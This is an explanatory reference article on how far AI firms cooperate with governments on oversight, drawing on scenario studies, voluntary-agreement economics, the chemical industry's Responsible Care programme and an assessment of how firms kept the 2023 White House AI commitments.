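# Cooperation between AI firms and governments on oversight, and what shapes its future level

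## What cooperation between AI firms and governments means, and what may shape it

An AI firm cooperates with a government on oversight when it gives the government, or outsiders the government accepts, information about its AI systems, access to them or a say over them. The firms that matter most here, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies own these models, so a government that wants to know what a new one can do before its public release usually has to ask the company.

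Governments began asking AI firms in earnest to cooperate on oversight in 2023, the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Firms have agreed to some requests and refused others, and it is unclear how willing they will be in 2030. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), a foresight study by the UK Government Office for Science, briefly claims that this depends on agreement among states on other global problems, the amount of conflict in the world, and whether supply chains stay global. None of these factors concerns a firm's dealings with its own government, so it is worth testing the claim against what firms and governments have done.

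### What counts as cooperation

Selling AI to a government does not count as cooperation on oversight. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the successor to the first study, notes that AI companies have signed military contracts worth millions of pounds in the United States. Such a contract lets a government use a model, but it need not require the firm to tell officials how it tested the model, or give them any power over the next release.

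Lobbying does not count as cooperation either, though the same document can contain both. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes policy submissions in which AI companies asked the US government for regulatory relief and offered voluntary cooperation in return. Anthropic urged officials to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". Anthropic and OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies build the ability to assess powerful AI systems quickly. The request to remove barriers is lobbying. The assessment proposal points towards oversight, but it is only advice to agencies and does not commit the firms to anything.

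Cooperation includes fulfilling duties set by law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) treats the choice between mandatory and voluntary obligations as a key difference among the jurisdictions that regulate AI companies. It credits voluntary obligations with flexibility, since companies can try different ways of meeting them. A government learns as much from a test result whether the test was required or voluntary. The distinction matters when explaining why firms cooperate, because voluntary cooperation reveals something about a firm's motives that compliance with a legal duty does not.

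### Four depths of cooperation

A pledge and a veto both count as cooperation under this definition, so any comparison needs a scale. The four-step scale below is original to this reference.

1. A promise. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, the subject of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*
2. Published information. Google DeepMind and the South Korean company Naver have each published a safety framework, a document on how the firm will manage the dangers of its models; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both.
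3. Access for outside testers. British testers examine models from American firms, though Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes a request from Washington that two of those firms hold models back.
4. Power for someone outside the firm to delay or stop a release. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of its GPT-5.6 model and to let officials approve customers one by one, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

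The GPT-5.6 case reached the deepest step of the scale through a request, which came out of conversations with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy over concerns about what a very capable model could do in the wrong hands. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners whom Washington had approved under a presidential executive order on AI. The public release followed about two weeks later, on 9 July, after what Stan describes as a government review. The length of the restriction doesn't affect the case's place on the scale, which measures only how much a government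 gets.

It also matters who holds the power. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the model to strengthen safeguards against hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay. Six weeks is about three times as long as the public waited for GPT-5.6 after its preview. The delay still falls short of step 4 because Anthropic made the decision itself.

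A promise of access stays on step 1 until a tester has the model. For example, President Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 in which the companies undertook to work with an "independent external auditor", an outside organisation that would assess whether their safety controls worked (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On the day of signing, no auditor had yet assessed anything under the accord. Step 3 can also be hard for outsiders to see. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

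### The claim in the 2023 scenarios

GO-Science wrote its first scenarios quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in November 2023. Their title page is dated January 2024. The UK government (2023) published a discussion paper for the summit on 25 October 2023, but did not add the scenarios to it as an annex until 28 April 2025.

Scenarios of this sort are stories about how the future could turn out, not forecasts, and officials use them to check whether a policy would hold up. The team consulted more than 70 experts and began with 27 sub-uncertainties, which are narrow open questions such as the supply of computing power or the public mood. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties, which are very important factors with very unclear outcomes: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. The team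 described two extreme outcomes for each factor in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. It checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and five of the 13 became scenarios.

In the chapter on geopolitical context, under the heading "International cooperation on AI", GO-Science writes that "the future level of cooperation between industry and government is also uncertain". This follows several paragraphs on declarations, summits and relations between the United States and China. GO-Science then says that the other sub-uncertainties will influence "this", which could refer to industry alone or to the whole outlook for AI governance, but includes firms in both cases.

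The first factor is cooperation on other global issues, above all climate change, and the case for it rests on precedent. After the Second World War, states founded the United Nations, the Bretton Woods system for international finance and a general agreement on trade, and each reinforced the others. GO-Science suggests that cooperation on other issues could reinforce cooperation on AI in a similar way. Its recent example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on global warming, which 196 parties signed. The United States left the agreement in 2020 and returned in 2021, and GO-Science asks whether leaders will regroup and what that would mean for global cooperation on AI.

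GO-Science expects more fighting to make cooperation harder in general, but its main example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, doesn't fit this well. It reports that the invasion appears to have strengthened relations between the West and its allies, as Finland had joined NATO and Sweden was about to. War may therefore divide rival blocs while bringing the members of each bloc closer together. An AI firm is based in one of those blocs, so a more violent world could lead it to cooperate more with its home government.

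The third factor is the supply chain for AI hardware, which is global and fragile. Components cross continents several times before a chip is finished, and according to GO-Science, Taiwan has 92% of the manufacturing capacity for the most advanced chips. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan disrupted a quarter of the world's silicon wafer production and closed several chip factories for months. The United States has responded to such risks with more than $50 billion for its own semiconductor industry. But the discussion ends with the question of how disruption would affect the development of frontier AI, without relating it to cooperation.

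GO-Science does not explain how any of these factors would affect a firm. Its passages on climate and conflict are about whether states can agree with each other. It is unclear why OpenAI would open its models to American officials any sooner because China kept its climate promises.

Other sources suggest how such links could work, and that they could either increase or reduce oversight. According to Reuters, the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before firms shared models with partners. If so, a government's view of its allies can directly affect what a firm shows to testers, even without a war or a broken treaty. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that companies also invoke competition with other countries when they ask for lighter rules at home, which would reduce oversight, whereas the security worries behind the GPT-5.6 request increased it.

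The method makes this gap easy to miss. Cooperation between industry and government has no axis of its own. The study's axis for global cooperation runs from aligned regulation, less conflict and steadier supply chains to the opposite of all three, so it cannot represent a violent world in which firms and their governments work closely together. GO-Science also kept new UK government interventions out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own ideas against them. This is sensible for that purpose, but it leaves little room for a firm that cooperates because it expects regulation.

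### What the 2026 revision changed

GO-Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* on 15 June 2026. The report kept the earlier method but rewrote the evidence, and it now has six critical uncertainties because it treats AI's effect on jobs separately. "Geopolitical context" became "Global cooperation". The annex on that subject keeps international cooperation, global conflict and globalised supply chains as sub-uncertainties. The report drops the item on climate and other global issues, as well as the sentence about industry and government.

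GO-Science gives no reason for either omission and includes neither in its list of changes. Anyone who cites the claim should know that GO-Science left it out of the next edition, though calling this a retraction would be too strong.

The remaining text is darker in tone. The revision describes global tensions as the highest since the aftermath of the Second World War and export controls as key levers in the chip trade. It also weakens the earlier assumption that conflict and cooperation exclude each other. At the favourable end of the new axis, strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue, but nations agree on shared standards for governing AI. The annex acknowledges that poor security might "mobilise cooperation", a possibility the 2023 claim did not include.

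The revision instead discusses firms and governments in a passage on access and cost, where GO-Science asks whether decisions about AI will stay in the private sector or whether governments will become more involved, through public-private partnerships or nationalisation. In one of its five scenarios, leading American companies are merged into such a partnership, which controls access to the most advanced systems. This question is bigger than the one it replaced, because cooperation on oversight requires a firm separate from the state, and full nationalisation would end that separation.

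### Forces inside a country

The influences in the 2023 claim are all international, but several domestic ones also clearly affect what a firm will accept. One is regulatory threat, meaning how likely the firm thinks it is that refusing a voluntary arrangement will lead to a binding rule. The September 2026 accord raised the possibility of turning its voluntary steps into law over time. On the same day, Rugaber and colleagues reported, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI, so a firm could reasonably have doubted the threat. Binding rules can also disappear for domestic reasons. A US order of 2023 required companies that built powerful models to share safety details with the government, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the end of that oversight to political transition, in this case a change of president.

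Incidents can quickly change how firms and governments weigh cooperation. When the accord appeared, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited recent disclosures of hacking by AI systems as a reason to distrust self-policing, and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of such caution comes from fear of the next accident and how much from fear of how a government would respond to it.

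Public opinion also matters. Rugaber and colleagues described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and opposition to data centres had spread across both parties. According to Trump, the executives agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. These concessions may ease local opposition to data centres, but they don't let anyone inspect a model. In Britain, GO-Science reports strong public support for regulating AI. Both of its studies discuss public sentiment mainly as an influence on AI adoption, and neither connects it to what firms concede to governments.

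Commercial interests can push a firm toward cooperation or away from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that a company that sincerely means to put safety first may still face pressure from shareholders to cut corners, and that it cannot credibly promise to keep its standards without outside enforcement. Firms also have customers to reassure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company wanted to make very confident safety claims so that people would feel less anxious. OpenAI's conduct over GPT-5.6 is consistent with both pressures. It went along with the government's preview but opposed making such previews a permanent requirement, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*. A single delay of about two weeks probably did the business little harm, but the same delay before every release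 would be a recurring burden, especially if competitors did not face it.

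## Why a firm accepts oversight that it could refuse

Since the early 1990s, companies around the world have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements to cut pollution, taking on costs that no law yet required. An AI firm that lets officials test its models does much the same. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998), which other economists have cited widely, explains such agreements as bargaining under the threat of a law. The firm gives up something now to avoid the risk of giving up more later. The paper's model is about pollution, but it shows how outside events could affect a firm's decision, which GO-Science's claim leaves unexplained.

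### A bargain under the threat of a law

A regulator and a firm discuss a voluntary level of pollution control, x. If they fail to agree, the legislature passes a law with probability p and otherwise does nothing. According to SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, lecture notes based on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, the firm accepts if the voluntary cost of x is no more than p times the cost of the law. The regulator accepts if x is worth at least p times the value of the law, which is what it expects from waiting.

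Both sides can gain from a deal. A firm that acts voluntarily can pick the cheapest method, whereas a law may prescribe one. The regulator gets a more certain result and saves itself work. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) includes this saving in its model, where the regulator must otherwise spend effort persuading legislators.

A numerical example shows how the limits move. Suppose the law would require level 10. Reaching level x costs the firm x² if it acts voluntarily and 1.2x² if the law requires it, so complying with the law would cost 120. The regulator values each step up equally and ignores the firm's costs, which simplifies the published models, where it weighs benefits against costs. For AI, x would stand for the amount of oversight, which has no natural unit. The four-step scale of depth can't provide one because it ranks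 kinds of cooperation without measuring the distance between them.

At p = 0.25, the firm expects to lose 30 by refusing (a quarter of 120), so it will accept any oversight level x up to about 5.5, where x² reaches 30. The regulator expects a level of 2.5 from waiting, so it will accept nothing lower. Any agreement will therefore fall between 2.5 and about 5.5. At p = 0.75, the same calculation gives a range of 7.5 to about 9.5.

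The gap between floor and ceiling exists mostly because costs rise faster than the level of oversight. Half the law's level costs the firm a quarter as much, so even without the saving from flexibility, it would accept a guaranteed level of 5 in place of a one-in-four chance of 10. Flexibility raises the ceiling by only another half-point. The model does not determine where in the range the two sides end up, since that depends on who bargains better. It is therefore hard to infer from an agreement how strong the threat of a law was. A deal at level 5, for example, is compatible with any p from about 0.21 to 0.5.

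In an earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) concluded that a larger threat generally raises the agreed level, and that a large enough threat makes the best level for society possible but not guaranteed. In the example, the firm would accept the full 10 once p reached about 0.83. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives real cases, including agreements in the German energy sector that followed threats of a carbon tax and Norwegian agreements prompted by a possible tax on packaging.

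Segerson and Miceli take p, the chance of a law, as given, but a firm can try to lower it by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) treats that chance as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmental groups. In the example, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 would save the firm 50 if agreements settle at the regulator's floor and 60 if they settle at the ceiling, so the firm could spend a good deal on lobbying and still gain.

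A firm can also lower p by acting early. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm first cleans up a little on its own. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one, which weakens the threat behind the later negotiation. In the model, this early self-regulation makes society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows, and better off when the regulator can only legislate. But if p is fixed and the regulator's effort instead changes how strict the law is, early self-regulation doesn't affect welfare. Still, the model gives governments a reason not to treat a firm's early promise as pure gain.

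### Favours and foreign rivals

A threatened law is only one of the things that can lead a firm to accept oversight. In *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, Segerson (1998) describes a food company that also considers any government subsidy for adopting safety measures, the extra sales and goodwill they would bring, and its expected loss from a contamination episode. With no subsidy and no threat of a law, the company still adopts the measures if the market benefits plus the reduction in expected losses exceed the cost. Accidents and public alarm could similarly lead an AI firm to accept oversight by raising what it expects to lose from the next failure, even in a country where nobody expects a law.

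Governments can reward firms with things other than cash. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and quicker reviews of water permits, according to Innes and Sam (2008). For an AI firm the reward might be a contract or an export licence. The table adds such a favour to the example, then doubles both the voluntary and the mandated cost. Competition from foreign firms might have that effect if every week spent on oversight became a week lost to a rival. Both steps are illustrative additions to Segerson and Miceli's model. They assume that the firm gets the favour only if it agrees, and that granting it costs the regulator nothing.

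| Situation | Levels the firm accepts | Range for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.25 | x² up to 30 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| p = 0.75 | x² up to 90 | 7.5 to 9.5 |
| p = 0.25, favour worth 30 | x² up to 30 + 30 | 2.5 to 7.7 |
| p = 0.25, both costs doubled | 2x² up to 60 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| p = 0.25, favour worth 30, both costs doubled | 2x² up to 60 + 30 | 2.5 to 6.7 |

A favour worth 30 lifts the ceiling from about 5.5 to about 7.7. With no threat of a law (p = 0), the favour alone supports a ceiling of 5.5, the same as a one-in-four chance of the law with no favour. A government that has ruled out regulation can therefore still get some cooperation, though perhaps not much. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that programmes built on modest assistance and good publicity may be weak tools, which governments use when political opposition prevents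 them from imposing a tax.

If pressure from foreign competitors doubles both the cost of oversight and the cost of the law that the firm is trying to avoid, the two changes cancel and the ceiling without the favour stays the same. Rivalry weakens cooperation in this model in other ways. It makes favours less effective, since a contract worth 30 now covers less of the cost, and the ceiling with the favour falls from 7.7 to 6.7. It can also lower p. Fleckinger and Glachant mention that a regulator seeking a law has to show that it would not do too much harm to the firm's competitiveness, and that is harder to show when foreign rivals are close behind. If p fell from 0.25 to 0.1, the ceiling without the favour would drop to about 3.5.

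The international factors in GO-Science's 2023 claim could therefore affect whether a firm accepts oversight, but only by changing the chance of a law, the relative costs of accepting and refusing, or the benefits a government offers in return. A more violent world might make military contracts more valuable, and so increase the most oversight a firm would accept to get them. Broken supply chains could have the same effect by making a licence more valuable.

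Domestic competition differs from foreign competition because a law also binds a firm's domestic rivals, whereas a pledge binds only the firms that sign it. If domestic rivalry doubled only the cost of the voluntary level, the ceiling at p = 0.25 would fall from 5.5 to about 3.9, and the firm would have reason to ask which others are signing.

### Leaving the pledge to others

If a few firms' promises are enough to hold off a law, the other firms can avoid it too without sharing the cost of keeping those promises. Dawson and Segerson describe two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning a profit of $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss that target. Under the tax, each firm would cut to 8 units and keep $64. If both cut to 8 voluntarily, each keeps $96. But if one firm still emits 10, the other has to cut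 to 6 to meet the target. The volunteer then keeps $84 and the free rider $100.

Each firm would prefer the other to volunteer, but if its rival stays out, a firm does better by volunteering and keeping $84 than by keeping $64 under the tax. Exactly one firm therefore joins. With more firms, the smallest group that can profitably meet the target joins, and the rest stay out. No member leaves the group, because if one did, they would all be taxed.

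The volunteers still meet the target, but the total cost is higher than under the tax because they do all the cutting. A tougher target makes the arrangement less secure. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12, a lone volunteer earns $36, no more than it would under the tax, and it also becomes a stable outcome for nobody to volunteer. Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that free riding can make an agreement less likely.

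A firm that hasn't signed an AI pledge may therefore still take the threat seriously. It may have judged that the largest firms' signatures would be enough. But Dawson and Segerson's result depends on a numerical target and a tax that follows if the industry misses it. A promise to manage risks responsibly contains no such number, so nobody can tell which firm's departure would make the deal fail, and members have less reason to stay.

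*A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds that when firms negotiate together, the one with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome. An agreement that needs every large firm's consent may therefore reflect the wishes of the firm that resists most.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists describe the same threat as a "shadow of hierarchy", meaning the possibility that government will impose rules if private arrangements fail. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied self-regulation in two European industries. The threat of legislation prompted the firms to regulate themselves. Once they had averted the legislation, however, only a weak threat remained while they carried out their commitments, and how well each sector performed depended on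 its market incentives.

The economic model fits this second stage poorly because it generally assumes that a firm that agrees also complies. Suppose the firm in the example signs at level 5 when p is 0.25, and the legislature then loses interest and p drops to 0.05. The firm would now accept no more than about 2.4. In the model, it has no reason to keep the rest of its promise unless breaking it would revive the threat or drive customers away. The level of cooperation at signing can therefore be a poor guide to the level two years later.

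### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry offers evidence on what happens to a pledge that no outsider checks. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, created the Responsible Care pledge and made it a condition of membership.

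The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no emissions levels. Each firm chose its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require third-party checks and had expelled nobody for falling short.

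King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions, and assembled data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and branch of the industry, so that a plant wouldn't look bad just because it was large or made an unavoidably dirty product.

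The firms that joined were larger and better known, and they polluted more than comparable firms. After joining, they improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or plants, so the study is better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to non-members.

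The study reports that its statistics explain little of the variation in improvement, and that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. It also covers only one programme. It does not test the bargaining condition, because the industry designed Responsible Care to repair its reputation and never agreed a level with a regulator.

A comparison with nuclear power strengthens the case for outside enforcement. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, another industry body, had a good record of reducing accident risk, according to work by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discuss. It twice passed its assessments of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of action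 by the commission can't explain all of the institute's success.

Defenders of Responsible Care replied that the programme had changed. One told the student newspaper at Lenox's university that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the trade press, Nick Basta allowed that the programme may have begun as a way to head off "an avalanche of regulation", but he thought its later compulsory audits remarkable. These replies concern changes made after the data ended in 1996, so they don't refute the finding about the earlier version. If anything, they support King and Lenox's proposed remedy, scrutiny by informed outsiders. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal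 report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme.

### Where AI may not fit the model

The bargaining model assumes that both sides know what they are trading, but an AI firm usually knows far more than a regulator about what its models can do and what a given test would cost. It can exaggerate the burden of a law, or promise a level of care that outsiders cannot verify. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry, one of the most measured in the United States, only because the law required detailed reporting, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

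The pollution models also leave out what an inspection might reveal. Cutting emissions makes a law less urgent, but letting officials examine an AI model may raise p if they find something alarming. A firm with bad news to hide therefore has a reason to refuse access beyond the cost of providing it, while one that expects a clean result might offer access freely to reassure the legislature.

Some firms want regulation. Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the aluminium company Alcoa testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation, and argued that any allocation of emission permits should reward past progress such as its own 22.5% cut in greenhouse gases since 1990. A law of that kind can hurt rivals more than it hurts the firm. Suppose that in the example this advantage reduced the law's net cost to the firm from 120 to 20. At p = 0.25 the firm would then accept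 a voluntary level of only about 2.2, which is below the regulator's floor of 2.5, so the two could not agree. The firm might still volunteer for more, but it would do so to shape or hasten the law rather than to avoid regulation.

In the models above, governments are mainly regulators, but they are also customers of AI firms. A contract raises the ceiling only if the firm would lose it by refusing oversight. Threatening to cancel an existing contract worth 30 raises the ceiling as much as offering a new one of the same value, so a government that buys a lot of AI can apply pressure without legislation. But governments can also depend on firms, and a defence ministry that relies on a firm's model may not want a law that would slow down the next version.

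## The White House commitments of 2023 and how far firms kept them

In May 2023 President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of several leading AI firms and warned them that the industry was responsible for the safety of its products. On 21 July seven firms accepted eight commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (Bloomberg Government, 2023) reports that this followed months of behind-the-scenes lobbying. Eight more firms signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as it prepared to release its Apple Intelligence features.

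### The eight promises

The September text, White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has each firm promise to:

1. test models through red-teaming, in which the firm's staff and outside experts look for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking;
2. work towards sharing information with other firms and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy;
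4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or similar means;
6. publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The sixth promise points to step 2 on the scale of depth (published information), and the first two could lead to step 3 (access for outside testers). None of the promises reaches step 4. Bloomberg noted that a firm could release a model without an outsider's approval, and that it had to report risks but not eliminate them.

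The July text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, was narrower than the September one. Its promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a firm that stayed behind the leaders could have kept releasing models to which the promises didn't apply. In the September text, these promises covered any model more powerful than the firm's own best one.

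In both versions, the firms say they intend the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". The clause doesn't specify which government's regulations would count, or who would decide whether they covered the same issues. It does show that both sides saw the commitments as a stand-in for law. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action".

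### Pressure and reward in 2023

Congress posed only a weak threat of regulation. Members had introduced bills to license AI releases and create a federal agency for the industry, but they were far from agreement, according to *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Biden's planned executive order could come sooner because it needed no vote. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, also opened an investigation into OpenAI that July, as Tech Brew (2023) reported.

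Some of the pressure came from the European Union, which was close to adopting AI rules. The Times reported that this had prompted many of the companies to encourage regulation in the United States. Foreign law is an international influence, but it isn't one of the three in GO-Science's claim. Neither the Times nor Bloomberg linked any firm's signature to war, climate diplomacy or the supply of chips.

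According to the Times, the commitments could help the firms forestall or shape legislation and show that they were handling the technology thoughtfully. Some firms were openly interested in shaping the rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company supported licensing for the most powerful models, and OpenAI presented the commitments as a contribution to the debate about new laws.

The promises also required little change from the companies. Experts told the Times that the companies' practices already reflected them, and a firm has its own commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing its model weights. Promises this modest are consistent with firms responding to a weak threat of legislation, but a firm that only wanted good publicity might have made the same ones.

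### How the firms scored

The White House created no mechanism to check whether the firms kept their commitments. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tried to check this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the official text. One indicator is whether a firm has a programme to detect insider threats.

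With 16 firms, this made 480 judgements. Two of the authors assessed each one independently, using only what the firms had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed in 76% of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The vague wording of the commitments was a main source of disagreement, which suggests that the firms could also have read the same promise in different ways.

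The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The commitments differed as much as the firms did:

| Commitment | Average score | Firms with full marks | Firms at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
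| Security of model weights | 23% | 1 | 10 |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on social risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | 0 | 5 |

The paper's scores for the commitment on model weights are inconsistent. Its abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 firms at zero, but its detailed scores produce the figures in the table. The entire difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in one version and full marks in the other. The commitment has the lowest average in both versions.

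The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading, because many firms got full marks without making any audio or image models. Among the eight that made them, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

The results on information sharing matter most for oversight. All 16 firms earned a point for joining a forum, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. NIST, the federal standards agency that housed the institute, said this testing would build on the commitments and on Biden's executive order. The commitments may therefore have helped outside testers gain access to two firms' models.

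The six highest-scoring firms were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The July signatories also did better than the September group, averaging 69% against 45%. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum, so the two comparisons largely overlap. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better, which would not be surprising, since company executives had negotiated the text with officials.

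### What the scores leave open

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a firm that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the firms had not promised to publish proof of what they did. They also had good reason to say little about how they protected model weights, since details could help a thief. Still, at least one firm had documented each of the three security measures in the study, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

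The scores can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A firm received credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if it undermined that step elsewhere.

The study also cannot show that the pledge changed what firms did, because Wang and colleagues scored each firm only once, after it had signed, and had no comparison group. King and Lenox, by contrast, followed chemical plants over ten years and compared members of Responsible Care with non-members. If the experts quoted in 2023 were right about existing practice, OpenAI might have scored close to 83% without signing the pledge.

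The study makes three recommendations for future commitments:

- They should be precise, stating the goal and what evidence would show that a firm had met it.
- They should fit each firm's role in the supply chain. The 2023 list asked companies that build few models of their own to guard model weights.
- The public should be able to verify them. Firms could, for example, publish a report six months after signing to explain what they had done about each promise.

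The third proposal would be the most useful for judging voluntary cooperation if firms also explained in their reports what they had changed because of the pledge, as the study recommends. Firms would still be reporting on themselves, so an outside check of the kind King and Lenox favoured would be a stronger test.

### The executive order and its repeal

Biden signed the promised executive order on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report safety-test results to the government for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold aimed at future frontier models. This made part of the firms' voluntary promise to share information mandatory. The order also gave federal agencies many tasks, and by July 2024 they had made more than 200 AI-related hires and issued draft guidelines on testing models for misuse, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris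 Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The commitments remained in place because they were the firms' own promises, and the firms never jointly withdrew them. By their own terms they should have continued, since the repeal left fewer federal rules on the same issues. But the repeal also removed the legal duty to report and made new federal regulation look less likely, so the firms had less reason to keep promises they found burdensome.

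### Reporting on the promises since 2025

Wang and colleagues had singled out Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments as a model for other firms because it linked the company's promises to its actions. In early 2025 Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, spotted the change. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

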